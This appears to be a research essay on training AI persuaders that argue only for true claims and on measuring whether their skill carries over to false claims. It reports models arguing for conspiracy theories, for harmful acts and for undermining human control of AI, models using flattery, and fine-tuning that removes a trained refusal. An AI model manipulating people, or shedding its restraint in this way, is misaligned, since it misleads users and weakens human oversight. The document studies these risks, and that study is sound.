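A model that argues only for what it knows to be true has still learned to persuade, and someone may want to use that skill to promote false claims. The danger depends on how often the model tries to persuade people of false claims (its willingness) and how much it changes their beliefs when it tries (its ability).

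### Low scores from capable models

An average persuasion score reflects both a model's willingness to persuade and its ability to do so. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, ran nine published tests on the same fifteen models, mostly with GPT-4.1-mini as the simulated audience. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 ranked in the top two on four of the five tests of rational persuasion, but in the bottom two on all three manipulation tests that gave consistent results. It scored zero on one of these, in which the model has to trick its partner into saying a secret word, because it refused every game.

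Another test comes from *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (2025). The model must write a paragraph of misleading evidence for a false answer to a factual question. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol almost never refused outright, but 64% of its paragraphs corrected the false answer instead of supporting it. When Dementaviciute and colleagues counted only the paragraphs that supported the false answer, GPT-5.6 Sol convinced the audience 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% across the models. The 91% may overstate its skill, because a model that supports only some falsehoods may favour the plausible ones. Still, a low score on false claims is poor evidence that a model lacks the skill.

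Tests on people support the same conclusion. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* reports nine experiments with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. How often Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how likely it was to succeed.

### What carries over to a false claim

The training scheme may make a model more persuasive in general, because clear explanations, good answers to objections and a friendly tone help with false claims as well as true ones. Penalizing the model for moving people toward falsehoods teaches it when not to use these skills, but doesn't necessarily remove them.

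The conversations that Jones and colleagues collected partly support this argument. Their AI advisers used more mathematics and more general principles, such as scientific laws, when they argued for right answers. But in an analysis that considered the tactics jointly, only flattery and misleading statements were reliably associated with winning people over. The odds of success were about 80% higher when the adviser used flattery, and about two and a half times as high when it did so in its first message. The researchers didn't assign tactics at random, so flattery may not be the cause. If it is, a persuader could learn to flatter while arguing only for true claims, and flattery would work for false claims too.

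The main reply is that some of what the persuader learns is hard to use for false claims. For example, skill at finding a relevant measurement helps only if somebody has made that measurement. *Causal Persuasion* (2026) formalizes this idea with a sender who tries to convince a receiver that one thing causes another. If the causal claim is true and the world is "rich" (roughly, there are enough other facts to reveal), the sender can always succeed. A deceptive sender can succeed only if the receiver's data do not settle the question.

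A puzzle in the study by Jones and colleagues shows that a falsehood can be hard to defend. A sourdough starter doubles in size every day, so it reaches half its ten-day size on day nine. When the researchers told AI advisers to argue for day five, the advisers openly gave up in 54% of conversations. However, no adviser gave up on 11 of the 30 puzzles. GPT-5 never gave up in 702 conversations, although the researchers had dropped the sourdough puzzle by then.

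The reply is weaker if the persuader can make up the evidence it lacks. *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* describes a case study in which many superficially plausible arguments were effective at persuading GPT-4o of a false answer to a general-knowledge question. The reply therefore holds best for claims that people can check on the spot, as with the sourdough, and worst for claims that depend on outside evidence.

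### Measuring the gap before and after training

An experimenter can measure the effect of training by telling the model to argue for a mixture of true and false claims, before and after training, and recording how far people move toward the assigned claim:

gap = average belief shift on true claims − average belief shift on false claims

change in gap = gap after training − gap before training

The gap before training is the truth advantage the model already had, so subtracting it from the gap after training leaves the part that training added. People should discuss the same claims in both tests and start from similar beliefs, since the truth advantage depends heavily on how confident they are.

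A larger gap doesn't show that the persuader has become safer. Here are invented results for two persuaders trained from the same model, in points on a 100-point scale.

| | True claims | False claims | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Careful persuader | 22 | 12 | 10 |
| Forceful persuader | 40 | 30 | 10 |

Training increased the gap by 5 points for both persuaders. The careful persuader moves people slightly less toward falsehoods than the original model did, while the forceful one moves them twice as far. The forceful persuader is twice as persuasive about everything, so its gap doubled even though it is no more selective. Anyone who reports the gap should therefore include the two averages used to calculate it.

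Even the careful persuader may be hiding something, because its 12 points depend on willingness as well as ability:

average shift on false claims = (share of conversations in which it tries × shift when it tries) + (share in which it doesn't × shift when it doesn't)

Suppose a model tries to persuade people in 30% of conversations and moves them 40 points, but declines in the other 70% and has no effect. Its average effect is 0.3 × 40 = 12 points. If someone removed its reluctance and it persuaded equally well in the remaining conversations, its average would rise to 40 points, and it would be more dangerous than the forceful persuader. A model that doesn't try can also move people away from the false claim, as when GPT-5.2 argued against the conspiracy theories it was supposed to promote.

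*AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026) suggests measuring a model's willingness to mislead by using questions with known answers and counting any discouragement of the right answer as an attempt. Researchers could do this when nobody has asked the model to persuade, when someone has asked it directly, and when it has some incentive to mislead.

Ability is harder to measure. Experimenters could drop the conversations in which the persuader gave up, but Jones and colleagues point out that this changes the sample, because a persuader may give up when its listener understands the subject well. Dementaviciute and colleagues note that developers can measure ability by testing a model before its final safety training. This works if restraint is trained last, but a signed reward teaches skill and restraint together, so there may be no earlier version with only the skill. Experimenters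 would instead have to remove the restraint from private copies of both the trained persuader and the original model, then compare how far each moves people toward false claims.

Researchers testing whether the trained skill can be used for false claims should use more than one kind of task. Across the eight consistent tests that Dementaviciute and colleagues ran, the average correlation between two tests' rankings of the models was only 0.25. A model that argues poorly for false trivia answers might still be good at persuading people to hand over their money.

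### How many people a test needs

The measure has four cells, for true and false claims before and after training. Suppose each person has one conversation, and individual belief shifts have a standard deviation of 25 points. With n people in each cell, the variance of the average shift in each cell is 25²/n. The change in the gap between true and false claims combines four independent averages, so its variance is 4 × 25²/n.

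For an 80% chance of detecting a real change at the 5% significance level, the change has to be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the significance threshold plus 0.84 for the power). Detecting a 5-point change therefore requires

n = 4 × 25² × 2.8² / 5² = 784

people in each cell, or 3,136 in total. Detecting a change of 2.5 points would take four times as many. Five points isn't an especially small effect either. It is about the size of the whole truth advantage that Jones and colleagues estimated for people who were 50% confident in their first answer.

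The study can check for harm separately without extra participants. Comparing the false-claim averages before and after training involves only two cells, so the same study could detect a change of about 3.5 points. But if the persuader tries to persuade in only 30% of its false-claim conversations, only about 235 of the 784 people in that cell will provide evidence of its ability. The study also needs many different claims, because 784 conversations about the canoe would mostly measure the effect of training on arguments about that one claim.

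### What training stages do to ability and willingness

No published experiment appears to have measured this gap before and after training with truth labels. The closest evidence on ability comes from *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026). They asked 835 Americans to read a text on each of ten political questions, such as whether Puerto Rico should become a state, and to give their opinion before and after. Three groups read texts from successive versions of a small Llama model. They trained the first version on conspiracy websites, trained it further on persuasive arguments to make the second, and then used preference optimisation on pairs of more and less persuasive arguments to make the third.

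| Text from | Average change in attitude |
|---|---|
| Neutral text | 0.056 |
| GPT-4 | 0.055 |
| Llama, conspiracy websites only | 0.103 |
| Llama, plus persuasive arguments | 0.178 |
| Llama, plus preference optimisation | 0.185 |

Training on persuasive arguments made a significant difference of about 0.3 standard deviations, but preference optimisation added almost nothing. This may be because the preference pairs came from the same collection of arguments, so the model had little left to learn. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, by contrast, imitation made no detectable difference, but selecting the most promising replies did. Neither study updated a model on an audience's reactions during training, as the full scheme would, and neither compared true claims with false ones.

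Training can make a model more willing to persuade even when the training material is honest. In *Emergent Persuasion*, Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen model with 7 billion weights on the same collection of arguments, without the deceptive ones. They then had a simulated user express disbelief in various claims, without telling the model to persuade anybody. The model tried to talk the user into a conspiracy theory in 23% of its first replies before training and 59% after. For claims about undermining human control of AI, the share rose from 25% to 33%.

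This result comes from one small model, and another language model judged what counted as an attempt. The training covered matters of opinion, so it didn't teach the model to hold back on false claims. A signed reward would penalise successful attempts to persuade people of false claims if they came up in training, but a gated reward wouldn't discourage them if the trainer assigned the false claim.

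### Attempts to persuade on harmful topics

Developers can also directly change a model's willingness to persuade, and they have done so unevenly. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Attempt to Persuade Eval, which instructs a model to argue for 600 claims to a simulated user who rejects them. The claims range from harmless opinions to support for violence. An evaluator model classifies whether each reply is an attempt to persuade, whatever its effect. Its labels matched those of human labellers 84% of the time.

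Most of the models readily argued for conspiracy theories. On 100 clearly harmful topics, GPT-4o tried to persuade the user 59 times, although it refused every time the researchers asked it directly for help with the same acts. Its safety training against helping with crimes had therefore not fully carried over to encouraging them. Similarly, a model that learned not to argue for false trivia answers might still argue for other false claims.

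Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) found in a follow-up, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never argued for the clearly harmful claims. But both refused only 15 to 20% of the time on conspiracy theories and on undermining human control. Gemini 3 Pro argued for almost everything, including the most extreme claims, which its predecessor had argued for about 35% of the time. When the researchers set Gemini 3 Pro to reason for longer, it argued for the most extreme claims about 25% of the time. In a small student replication, Begmuratov tested four models with public weights on 100 conspiracy claims, and they were willing to argue for 85 to 100% of them.

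Low willingness is achievable, but it can disappear with the next release or when later fine-tuning removes a trained refusal from an existing model. After Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, it refused almost none of the harmful requests.

If a persuader's weights are public, anyone with the skill and equipment can retrain it to remove the restraint, and the developer can't take the model back. The restraint then protects only against people who don't bother to do this. Before releasing the weights, a developer should therefore measure how far the model moves people toward false claims without the restraint, and compare that with models that are already public.

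A company that hosts the model on its own computers can watch for misuse, restrict fine-tuning and withdraw the model. But hosting doesn't by itself stop users from changing the model's behaviour. Kowal and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, even though its weights are private.

### Whether to build such persuaders

Supporters can argue that persuasive models already exist and will spread falsehoods whether or not anybody builds one that favours the truth. A model that favours the truth could explain vaccines to a worried parent, or answer a rumour while it is still spreading. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) describes conversations in which a language model tries to convince people that a conspiracy theory about the attempt on Donald Trump's life is false. However, it is hard to train models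 on such fast-moving events because reliable labels may not be available until after the rumour has spread.

The training's benefit is what it adds to models people can already use, such as GPT-4o, which debunked conspiracy theories well even when told to be accurate. Stubborn listeners seem most likely to need a better persuader, but even with them there may be little room for improvement. Jones and colleagues estimate that advisers with no special persuasion training persuaded 77% of people who were 90% confident in a wrong answer. A trained persuader might add more on political or religious beliefs, which are probably much harder to change than beliefs about a puzzle. However, trustworthy labels are also hardest to get on those subjects.

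Opponents can object that the scheme produces a general persuasive skill with a removable restraint. The sneaky prover in a prover-verifier game is an especially clear case because it is trained to deceive, but a persuader that has only argued for true claims could raise the same problem. The objection would be much weaker if, with the restraint removed, the model shifted beliefs toward false claims no more than it did before training. Until someone measures this, the objection is a strong argument against releasing the weights and a weaker one against a hosted model whose owner controls fine-tuning.

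A third position is that models should inform people without trying to persuade them. The Qwen model that Chang and colleagues started with typically described several sides of a question, while the trained version often took one side and argued for it. A model that lays out the evidence does less damage when it is wrong, and it leaves the judgement to the reader. But describing several sides can mislead readers on a settled question, such as whether the water level falls, because only one answer is correct.

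Just stating the answer doesn't work well either. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, among participants who received no feedback, one-line hints persuaded only 25% of those who disagreed with a right answer, while AI advisers who could discuss the answer persuaded 81%. These figures cover the first four questions, where advisers who were right had been right every time. An informing model would therefore have to explain its answer and respond to questions, which would make it much like an honest persuader.

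The informing model and the persuader could still differ in what their training rewards. A trainer could reward the informing model when readers can solve a related problem, whether or not they report a change of mind. If a model trained this way corrected false beliefs about as well as a persuader did, there would be little reason to train the persuader.
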